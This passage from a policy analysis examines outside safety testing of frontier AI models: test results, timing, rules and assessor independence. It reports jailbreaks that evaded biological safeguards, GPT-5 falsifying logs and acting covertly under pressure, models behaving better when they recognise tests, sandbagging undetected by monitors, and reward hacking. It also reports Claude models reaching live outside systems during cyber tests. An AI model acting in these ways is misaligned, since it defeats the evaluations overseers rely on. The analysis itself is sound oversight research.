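SecureBio's results were mostly reassuring about the change from o3 to GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and o3 scored 42.0%. But both did far better than human experts, who averaged 22.6% on questions matched to their specialities, in a test meant to be hard for experts. In agent tests, where the model has to carry out a task, GPT-5 with its safeguards refused every prompt. A helpful-only version, trained to answer any request, performed about as well as o3's equivalent. It scored 0.15 in a test of automating a common laboratory procedure, while people scored 0.22.

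These scores show that GPT-5 was not much more dangerous than o3, but not that it was safe. The virology test may also be nearing the limit of its usefulness. Later in its testing work, SecureBio reported that a pre-release checkpoint outperformed every human specialist on the test. Scores above that level are hard to translate into added danger because there are no human scores to compare them with.

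Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, tested GPT-5's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that it would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, largely because it failed all the hard ones. But there were only four hard challenges, and a model able to solve half of all such challenges would fail four randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The model also had only 50 turns per challenge, and a real attacker could allow it more.

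Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples, looking for covert or deceptive actions. GPT-5 took such actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. These scenarios put the model under pressure to deceive, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The rates depended heavily on wording. In one test, the model falsified a log 3.4% of the time when it had an ordinary goal and 20.7% of the time when the prompt made that goal its only measure of success.

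Apollo also found that GPT-5 often reasoned about the purpose of the evaluation, and did so less in the runs where it acted covertly. This suggests that the model behaved somewhat better when it thought it was being tested. If so, it would probably deceive people more than 4% of the time in the same situation outside a test.

Several groups attacked the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. They included FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and Gray Swan, which runs a platform where many people try to break models.

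| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 people with biology PhDs, working for OpenAI | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 reports of possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged 3 practically useful for weapons development and said its output monitor would have blocked them |
| FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses, but no attack that passed every safeguard and still produced high-quality answers |
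| People on Gray Swan's platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports (0.98%). In a sample of 60, the monitor would have blocked 58, and the other 2 were grading errors |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | Several ways past the model's refusals, one of which evaded every safeguard |

The UK institute had non-public information about how the safeguards worked, so an ordinary attacker would have had a harder time finding the same weakness. OpenAI was fixing the weakness when it published the card, and said that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. But without the institute's attack, OpenAI would have seen three reassuring results about a defence that could be completely bypassed. This supports the Forum's warning that results depend on the testers.

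### A comparable round in 2026

The GPT-5 results are for a model that is now more than a year old, and tests of OpenAI's 2026 models have produced more worrying results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes outside tests by Irregular, Apollo and the US and British government institutes. Irregular ran three sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

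The nearest equivalent to the 2025 tests is Irregular's suite of short challenges, which covers the same three areas: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading detection. GPT-5 averaged success rates of 49%, 35% and 51%, and Astra averaged 100%, 100% and 52%. The comparison is rough because the 2025 set had 36 challenges and the 2026 set had 22.

The suite is largely too easy for a model that always succeeds in two of its three areas. In Irregular's newer test, FrontierCyber, models try to break into real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in mobile devices, and Irregular is disclosing them to the companies responsible.

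FrontierCyber's difficulty ratings are less convincing than its totals. Irregular groups challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges (39%) than on medium ones (30%). Irregular treats it as significant that neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" group, but if the ratings don't predict which challenges are hard for models, this is weaker evidence of a limit on their abilities.

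Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributed more capability to the model than Irregular had demonstrated. It classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level, because with the right tools it could find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Outside testers can understate a model's danger if they have less time, computing power or knowledge of the model than its developer, even though outside testing is usually justified as protection against companies that understate danger.

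The card also makes the reasoning-based checks from 2025 look less dependable. METR and Apollo had both read GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deception. Astra could sandbag on tests without detection, though OpenAI stressed that this happened when it had instructed the model to evade its monitors. Still, an outside assessor who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning learns less than METR did from GPT-5's. Forkast reported that Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that the model appeared to recognise a test, in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

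Third-party cyber tests can also cause harm. The Forum did not list this among the tests' limits in 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test environment connected to the internet.

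### Asking experts how much a model would help

OpenAI also asked specialists for their opinion on ChatGPT Agent, a system released in July 2025 that browses the web and runs code for users. The experts invented their own biological scenarios, worked through them with a helpful-only model, and scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI calls this method subject-matter expert probing and says it also used it for GPT-5. It distinguishes the method from red teaming, which tries to break particular safeguards.

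OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with the system and filled in a survey. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, and the system gave some incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

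This is closer to supplementation than to an independent test. The experts chose the scenarios, but OpenAI wrote the survey and drew the conclusions. The experts' judgement covers things a multiple-choice test misses, such as whether a wrong detail would ruin an experiment. But the figure of 7.7 out of 10 has no margin of error or human baseline, and seven other experts might well have given a different one. The experts were also estimating what a novice could do, which is difficult for people who haven't been novices for years.

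OpenAI also tested novices directly. Contractors with science backgrounds outside biology took quizzes about producing two dangerous biological agents, one quiz with ChatGPT Agent and one with only search engines and other resources. For one biological agent, the group with ChatGPT Agent averaged 50.5% and the group without it averaged 44.7%. For the other, the averages were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

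OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations, and found no evidence of one that large, though a smaller effect remains possible. The published averages and intervals for the first quiz imply an effect of about 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Participants also used a version with safeguards, so the novice study measured how much help the product would give. The experts had used the helpful-only model and were judging what it could do without safeguards.

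Later research found much larger gains for novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported that novices with language models outperformed people who had only the internet, and even experts on some tasks. These were computer-based tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the experts' view that novices would still struggle in a laboratory. But it is a good reason to measure novices' performance instead of relying on specialists' impressions.

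### OpenAI's 2026 playbook

The Forum asks assessors to document their approach and report limitations, but says little about how to test a modern model well. The most detailed advice from a member is OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026). It concentrates on agents, which use tools to work through a task over many steps. An agent's score depends on its harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and controls when it retries a failed step.

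OpenAI argues that the right harness depends on what the assessor wants to claim. To estimate the most a model can do, the assessor should use the strongest credible setup that a capable user would have. To compare two models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, it should build the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could manage. METR's time horizon suits comparison because METR applies the same tasks and a few standard harnesses to each batch of models. Irregular's cyber tests are meant to show what a model could do, so they need stronger elicitation.

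The limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes) or turns can matter as much as the harness. In the UK institute's simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing a score like this as a lower bound. By that standard, Pattern Labs' result for GPT-5, measured with a limit of 50 turns, is a lower bound on the model's ability.

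OpenAI wants assessors to report, subject to security and confidentiality:

- **The claim:** whether the test estimates a maximum ability, compares systems or tests safeguards.
- **The tasks:** enough detail to show which skills or failures they measure.
- **The system tested:** the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards.
- **The resources:** turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, including the expected cost of each success where relevant.
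- **The elicitation:** how the assessor drew out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
- **The checks:** how the assessor looked for anything that could distort the score, and what it did about confirmed cases.

The checks look for faulty tasks and for models that exploit flaws in the scoring (reward hacking), refuse tasks they could do, already know the answers from their training data, or deliberately underperform (sandbag). In METR's test of GPT-5.4, human reviewers found that some of the model's successes were reward hacking. Removing them cut the model's estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6 hours.

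Sandbagging is harder to test for. Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release, and the model still answered almost every question correctly. But Apollo found signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The model may not have been inclined to sandbag, or it may have avoided sandbagging because it recognised the test.

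The playbook gives assessors much more to work with than the Forum's report, but it leaves some of the hardest questions open. It explicitly does not address how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is Apollo's speciality and part of METR's work, and it gives no way to decide when elicitation has been strong enough. OpenAI now advises assessors on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This should reduce underestimates of what the models can do, because OpenAI knows its models best. But it also gives OpenAI some influence over assessors' methods, which are valuable because they differ from OpenAI's, so assessors should run their own setups as well.

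Publishing a reporting standard doesn't ensure that developers follow it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared developers' reports with *STREAM*, an earlier independent standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and found large gaps. OpenAI's o3 report wholly or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

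Irregular's public account of its Astra tests also omits items on OpenAI's list. It describes the tasks and success rates, but not the harness, the limits on turns or tokens, or any checks for reward hacking or refusals. Without the limits, a reader can't tell whether Astra left 140 challenges unsolved because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of turns or tokens. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as groundwork for formal standards, which the company hopes to develop through the Appia Foundation, a body it helped found under the Linux Foundation.

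## When a model should be assessed, and when members have done it

The Frontier Model Forum leaves each company to decide when to bring in third-party assessors. Its 2025 report describes developers as engaging them "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The report doesn't define a meaningful signal, but judging by the rest of the text, it is a result that reflects how the model will behave in use and comes from people competent to produce it.

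### The Forum's criteria

The Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a capability threshold. It takes the same view of novel mitigations, presumably because a company has no record of how a new safeguard fails. For example, OpenAI added misalignment monitoring to all customer tool use in GPT-6 Astra. By the Forum's criteria, that monitoring was a strong candidate for outside testing before launch.

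A company also needs outside assessors for highly specialised or classified subjects, because it may lack the data or expertise to test the model on them itself. For example, staff without a security clearance can't check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against classified information.

The deployment context, such as whether a few customers or the whole public will get the model, also affects how much outside work a company does and of what kind. So does in-house expertise. A company that employs experienced virologists has less need to hire others to write its tests, though its own staff can't give an independent opinion of those tests.

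The best time also depends on the type of assessment. The Forum wants methodology reviews early, while the company can still change its tests, and describes holistic review as often the last step. Open-ended assessment works best on a version that is close to release or already released, because an unfinished model may have quirks that later training removes. Testers can attack safeguards only after the company has built them. A company that used all of these would therefore need outsiders at least twice, once while it was designing its tests and again in the last weeks before launch, when the model was nearly finished and the company had the least time.

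The Forum's report does not require companies to bring in outside assessors, even when a model crosses a threshold. The Forum writes that developers "may" arrange outside work "where appropriate". It also sets no minimum testing period, so a company could give assessors two days with a model before launch without departing from the guidance.

The Forum also doesn't discuss a company's own use of a model before release, although staff may have relied on the model for weeks by then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, during prerelease testing, the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Some of the dangers that frameworks cover, such as a model speeding up AI research or sabotaging it, can arise inside the company before any customer has access. When METR (2026) evaluated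 Claude Opus 5.5, one of its main questions was whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. If such a question is answered only on launch day, staff may already be using the model.

### Two invented models

Suppose a company is preparing to release two models, Wren and Heron. Wren is a small, cheap model for summarising documents. It scores 20% on the company's main biology test, against a threshold of 50%, and does worse than the company's current flagship in every risk area. It will have the same safeguards as the flagship.

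Heron, the new flagship, scores 47% on the biology test. Its predecessor scored 35% six months earlier. The company plans to offer Heron to anyone with an account and to use a monitoring system that its staff built for this release.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for Wren. An outside biologist might check that the test was suitable and that staff scored it properly. The Forum recommends outside work only where appropriate, so the company could also release Wren without consulting any outsiders. That would probably be reasonable, since a model weaker than one already on sale adds little danger.

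Heron meets almost every criterion. It is near a threshold, the subject is specialised, the monitor is new and the release is wide. The Forum suggests that such a model might benefit from assessors using their own methods as well as checking the company's. A careful company might ask virologists to review its biology test while Heron is still in training, then have a second team test a near-final version with its own tasks and a third team attack the monitor.

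The guidance leaves all of that to the company, including what counts as "approaching" a threshold. Three percentage points sounds close, and scores have been rising by two points a month, so the next version could cross the threshold in about six weeks. But the company could equally say that Heron hasn't crossed it. The company also decides how long the assessors get, which version they test, whether staff may use Heron in the meantime, and whether to delay the launch if the assessors ask for more time. If it employs virologists, it could give that as a reason not to use outside assessors.

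A deeper problem with using closeness to a threshold as the reason to invite outsiders is that the company itself measures how close the model is. The worse its tests are at detecting danger, the less likely it is to seek a second opinion. Suppose its staff are bad at drawing out Heron's best performance, and Heron scores 30% in their tests when it could score 55%. Heron would be over the threshold, but it would look much like Wren, and the company would see little reason to bring in anyone who might discover the error.

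Anthropic has faced something like the Heron decision. In its published assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, the company's second threshold for biological risk. It released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's view of the model's ability to do AI research, but it didn't cover biological risk, so it couldn't reduce that uncertainty.

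Anthropic made the same decision about CB-2 for the next version, Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, teams wrote reports with the model's help, and no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model hadn't reached CB-2 but wanted Anthropic to clarify what kind of higher number would have triggered it. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how close the model is to CB-2.

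The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a May 2025 brief in which the Forum tried to define, for the industry as a whole, the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessments or stronger safeguards. The brief could help members agree on a threshold, but it doesn't commit them to an outside assessment of a model that reaches it.

### What the six members have disclosed

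A company that publishes nothing about outside testing may still have done some under a confidential agreement. Usually only the company or its would-be testers can establish that none was done.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 November 2026. METR (2026) had tested a pre-release version for its ability to do AI research. Mowshowitz discusses the system card's section on testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

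Several outside groups tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes findings by the UK institute and Apollo Research, and Irregular tested the model's cyber abilities. MindStudio, a software vendor, reported that Apollo had roughly three days for its testing.

When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it mentioned early access for the UK institute and independent assessments by Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, but didn't specify which risk areas each tester covered. Meta reported in its April 2026 announcement of Muse Spark that Apollo had evaluated a version close to launch. Amazon's 2025 paper on the critical risks of Nova Premier describes expert red-teaming and studies of how much the model would help an attacker. Microsoft named no outside safety assessor when it announced MAI-1-preview in August 2025.

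| Member and model | Outside testing before release | Who, and in what areas | Time allowed | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Yes | METR on AI research; UK AI Security Institute on alignment | METR's observations date from 47 days before release | System card and METR's summary |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes | UK AI Security Institute on agents exceeding their instructions; Apollo on deception; Irregular on cyberattacks | About three days for Apollo, according to MindStudio | System card and Irregular's own account |
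| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Yes | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode; areas not matched to testers | Not stated | Launch announcement |
| Meta, Muse Spark (April 2026) | Yes | Apollo on alignment | Not stated | Launch announcement |
| Amazon, Nova Premier (April 2025) | Yes | Nemesys Insights on CBRN weapons | Not stated | Amazon's evaluation paper |
| Microsoft, MAI-1-preview (August 2025) | Not disclosed | None named | Not disclosed | Launch announcement |

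The Google, Amazon and Microsoft rows cover models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what those companies do now. Microsoft's row is also weak because MAI-1-preview was an early in-house model, and if it was far from every threshold, it would have needed little third-party assessment under the Forum's guidance.

The rows that report outside testing also mean different things. OpenAI's testers covered three distinct risks. Google named four organisations, but its announcement doesn't make clear whether any of them examined biological risk. A "yes" in the table shows only that somebody outside the company tested something before release, which is an easy standard to meet.

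The clearest case of a missing assessment is Anthropic's decision not to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute, which had worked with Anthropic before. METR did test the model before release, so Anthropic could correctly report outside testing while refusing a government tester. The institute appeared again in the system card for Mythos 5.2, about two months later.

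Neither decision breached the Forum's guidance, which doesn't call for a member to use the same assessors from one model to the next. But testers who see every version can run the same tests each time and notice a sudden change. The gap therefore left one result missing and also made it harder to tell when a new ability appeared.

### How long outsiders get

METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025. Anthropic gave it ten business days each with Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5. Three days for Apollo would be much shorter than either period. These figures come from different companies and kinds of test, so they don't establish a trend, but all of the periods are short for designing tasks, running them and reading what the model did.

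Short assessment periods probably affect what an assessor chooses to do. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own evaluations. For Opus 5.5, METR used five tasks. It called both assessments preliminary. In the Forum's terms, the work on Mythos 5.1 was closer to confirmation than to robustness, even though METR is one of the Forum's two examples of an organisation that tests with its own methods.

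Assessors can run short of hard tasks as well as time with the model. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it chose a minimal set of tasks that it hoped would quickly show the most the model could do. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. Another week of access probably wouldn't have helped much, because METR needed to have the harder tasks ready before the model arrived.

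METR published summaries of four pre-release evaluations of Anthropic models between 9 June and 9 November 2026. The summaries for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came three weeks apart, and METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from the day after the Opus summary. At that pace, an assessor is likely to start on the next model before building new tests for it.

Starting earlier would give assessors more time, but the model they test may then differ from the one that customers get. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 are about a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR tested it almost seven weeks before release, which left Anthropic ample time to respond to any findings but also left time for the model to change.

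Safeguards can also change after outside assessors have finished. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, and that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix had worked.

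Such a retest would usually be quick, since the testers already have the attack and only need to see whether it still succeeds. The Forum's report doesn't mention retesting, but the Forum could recommend that companies reserve time for it whenever they change a safeguard in response to an outside finding.

### Rules that set the occasion

Lawmakers, officials and companies have made a growing number of proposals for outside assessment, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys many of those in the United States. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to settling the decision about Heron. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

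Signatories to the Code must complete a full assessment of severe risks before they put a model on the EU market, and qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each of those risks. Signatories can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, twice what METR had for Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

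Heron's developer, if it had signed, would therefore need outside biology testing before selling the model in the EU. Wren could probably use the first exception, because it is weaker than the current flagship. The Forum's criteria lead to roughly the same result, except that they would let the developer decide to release Heron without outside testing. The exception brings back part of the earlier problem, since a company may rely on its own tests to conclude that a new model is no riskier than an old one. Because the full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, the Code does much less about staff who use Heron for months before then.

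Illinois's frontier AI law, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares such auditors to financial accounting firms, because they would investigate a company's safety protocols and whether it obeys the law.

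A yearly audit can find weaknesses that persist from one model to the next, such as a poor process for deciding when to delay a release. It is much less useful for catching a problem in a particular model. METR's four Anthropic summaries came out about 51 days apart on average, and a company releasing models at that rate would launch about seven between audits. Unless an audit coincided with Heron's launch, the auditor would first examine Heron when customers were already using it.

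The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also concerns a company's controls rather than the release of a particular model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement. Because monitoring begins during training, the external auditor could examine a company's controls on a model before its release.

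The signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, so an auditor who started work on 1 January might have no settled standards to audit against. Amazon and Microsoft, a third of the Forum's members, have not signed the Accord. It does not legally bind its signatories, though President Trump called it morally binding.

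An earlier federal measure, an executive order Trump signed in June 2026, encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. Drafts of the order had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that the government would use the time to look for national-security risks and that companies take part voluntarily. Thirty days is about twice as long as METR's ten business days, but a developer can decline, as Anthropic declined the British institute's test.

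### The argument over flexibility

The Frontier Model Forum defends flexibility mainly because the field is immature, with few qualified assessors and missing standards, and because its members want different things from outside assessments. It expects these assessments to change along with companies' internal testing as the field matures. A fixed schedule could also force assessors to test an unrepresentative version of a model, or to spend their time on models like Wren.

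People outside the industry have related worries. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. If a law named particular tests, they might soon be useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways that harm arises, or protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company could cite a hurried test as proof that its model was safe.

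Assessors are scarce, but a rough calculation suggests this is a weak reason to leave the choice to companies. Suppose each of the six members releases four important models a year, and each model needs 20 business days of outside testing in each of four risk areas. That comes to 6 × 4 × 4 × 20, or 1,920 team-days a year, which is eight or nine full-time teams working 230 days each. Doubling the figure to allow for writing new tasks gives about 17 teams. Recruiting that many with the right skills would be difficult, and some of the work would need security clearances. But the cost would be small for companies of this size, and they would have more reason to help train assessors if they had committed to using them.

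The scarcity of assessors' time is also a much better reason to exempt models like Wren than to allow discretion over Heron. If that time is short, a rule should direct it to the models closest to a threshold. The Forum's criteria already identify those models reasonably well, if the company's own measurements are sound.

The main objection to discretion is that companies have an incentive to avoid further testing. A company decides whether to arrange more tests when they are most likely to delay its product, and perhaps when a competitor is about to release a rival. Even a team acting in good faith may believe, after months of work on a model, that its own tests are enough, and the outsiders who could correct it have no right to be consulted.

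*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from audits limited to a set period up to continuous verification that should withstand deception. Continuous verification removes the need to choose when to assess a model.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for a more lasting presence, with independent evaluators embedded in every frontier company and examining any significant incident of real-world harm. Surprisingly, the Frontier Model Forum's criteria don't include incidents. An incident is evidence that the company's earlier judgement may have been wrong, and can prompt a second opinion even when the company's test scores look reassuring.

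The better arguments for flexibility are about methods. Assessors should be able to change their tests as models change, and a rule that listed the tests would probably become outdated. Those arguments don't show that a company should decide whether anyone tests Heron, or whether three days is long enough. A member could settle both in its own framework without waiting for a law. It could commit to outside testing of every model more capable than any it has released, regardless of the model's threshold scores, and allow at least 20 business days for the testing before release or wide use by staff.

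For Heron, that might delay the launch by up to a month, depending on how much of the testing could overlap with other preparation. When companies release new models every few weeks, a month's delay is a real commercial cost, and probably the main reason the Forum's report contains no such commitment.

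## Who may assess, and what counts as independent

The Frontier Model Forum lists the qualities a good third-party assessor should have and leaves each company to judge who has them. It also wants assessors to be independent, but it has no rule about whether they may own shares in the developer, take its money or sell it other services. The lack of such a rule matters more now that member companies are inviting assessors to work inside their offices and one of them, Anthropic, expects to put at least $1 billion into the work.

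### What the Forum asks of assessors

The Forum asks every assessor to have expertise in the risk being assessed, to test and report rigorously, and to maintain good security. Security covers data handling, confidentiality agreements and control over who can see sensitive material, and the Forum wants assessors to demonstrate it before they receive any privileged access.

Harder assessment work requires more expertise. A person reviewing a safety case should have experience with structured safety arguments and be able to anticipate how an attacker would bypass a safeguard. A person designing new tests should know how to get the best performance from a model and how to identify the ways harm might occur.

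No organisation certifies that assessors have these qualities. The Forum describes accreditation standards as "in early stages", so for now the developer decides who is qualified. A developer can judge an assessor's security reasonably well, since it will suffer if its own secrets leak. Its judgement of rigour is less trustworthy. The most rigorous candidate is also the most likely to find a flaw that delays a launch, and a company that prefers a gentler assessor can say it doubted the stricter candidate's methods. Readers of a system card see only the name of the assessor the company picked.

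The security requirement probably favours large firms. A biosecurity group with five staff may know more about pathogens than a consultancy with thousands, but the consultancy already has secure offices, lawyers and a compliance department. The consultancy is also more likely to do other business with the developer. A developer can help small groups meet the requirement by providing secure premises itself. In a six-week pilot at OpenAI, staff of the non-profit evaluator Transluce will work on site, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

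Companies also tell assessors what to work on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors. Customers normally specify the work they want, but this is awkward when an assessor's job is to tell the public whether the company is right.

### How the Forum uses the word "independence"

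"Independence" has several meanings in the Forum's report. Every effective assessment should have "independence of judgment", so that the assessor reaches its own conclusions. Robustness work also needs methodological independence, meaning the assessor is free to choose and design its own tests. Anyone who reruns a developer's tests must stay independent of the development process, which would presumably rule out a person who helped train the model. A reviewer of a whole safety case needs "sufficient independence to challenge embedded assumptions". The Forum also says outside assessors have "scientific independence", but does not explain the term.

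An outsider could check who designed the tests and who helped build the model, but nobody can directly check independence of judgement or willingness to challenge assumptions, because these are states of mind. Other professions protect these qualities by limiting influences that tend to distort them, such as money and family ties, which the Forum does not do.

Suppose Heron's developer asks a virologist to assess the model's biological risk. The company already pays her $400,000 a year for advice on its products, and she owns some of its shares. She had no part in training Heron, and she designs her own tests. She is honest, knows the subject and is willing to argue with the company's staff. She is independent in every sense the Forum's report uses, though she would lose money if her findings delayed the launch.

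The Forum allows for "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" in open-ended assessment, which confirms that the omission is real. Employees draw a salary from the developer and often own its shares, so "independent" can't refer to pay or ownership.

The lack of a financial test for independence in the Forum's report is partly defensible. Much of the work it describes doesn't need financial independence. For example, a biologist who writes test questions for a company's internal use is only helping the company do its own job better. The report also excludes auditing, where rules about money are normal. But a company that cites an outside opinion as a reason for the public to trust its model is asking readers to rely on the assessor's impartiality. The Forum could have set a financial test for only that kind of assessment.

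### Stricter definitions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI systems, published its open letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September 2026. Under the letter's minimum conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or do other significant business with them. Evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, and should disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. The association also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

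Under these conditions a developer can still pay an evaluator. The letter rules out only pay that depends on the findings and other business that is "significant", a word it doesn't define. The rule against other business may be a good one, but it also suits some of the signatories, including the heads of Transluce and FAR.AI, because it would exclude many of the consultancies that might compete with them for this work.

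The letter refers to a fuller standard, AEF-1, which includes a checklist of disclosures. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that the checklist has large gaps. Its employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so a person who left the developer last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. In METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the checklist recorded "No" although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

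METR disclosed the job talks itself, though the checklist didn't require it to, which is to METR's credit but shows a weakness in the checklist. Disclosure is also a limited remedy, because a reader who learns about the job talks can distrust the result but can't tell what a different evaluator would have concluded.

Anthropic set out its own criteria on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. It asks for expertise in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong. For independence, it says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This is much more specific than anything in the Forum's report, which Anthropic helped to fund. The equity rule covers an evaluator's shares in the company, but a company's shares in its evaluator would count only if they made the evaluator dependent.

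*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, proposes the most demanding scheme. It includes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

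| Source | Ownership | Money | Who decides that an assessor qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No rule | No rule | The developer |
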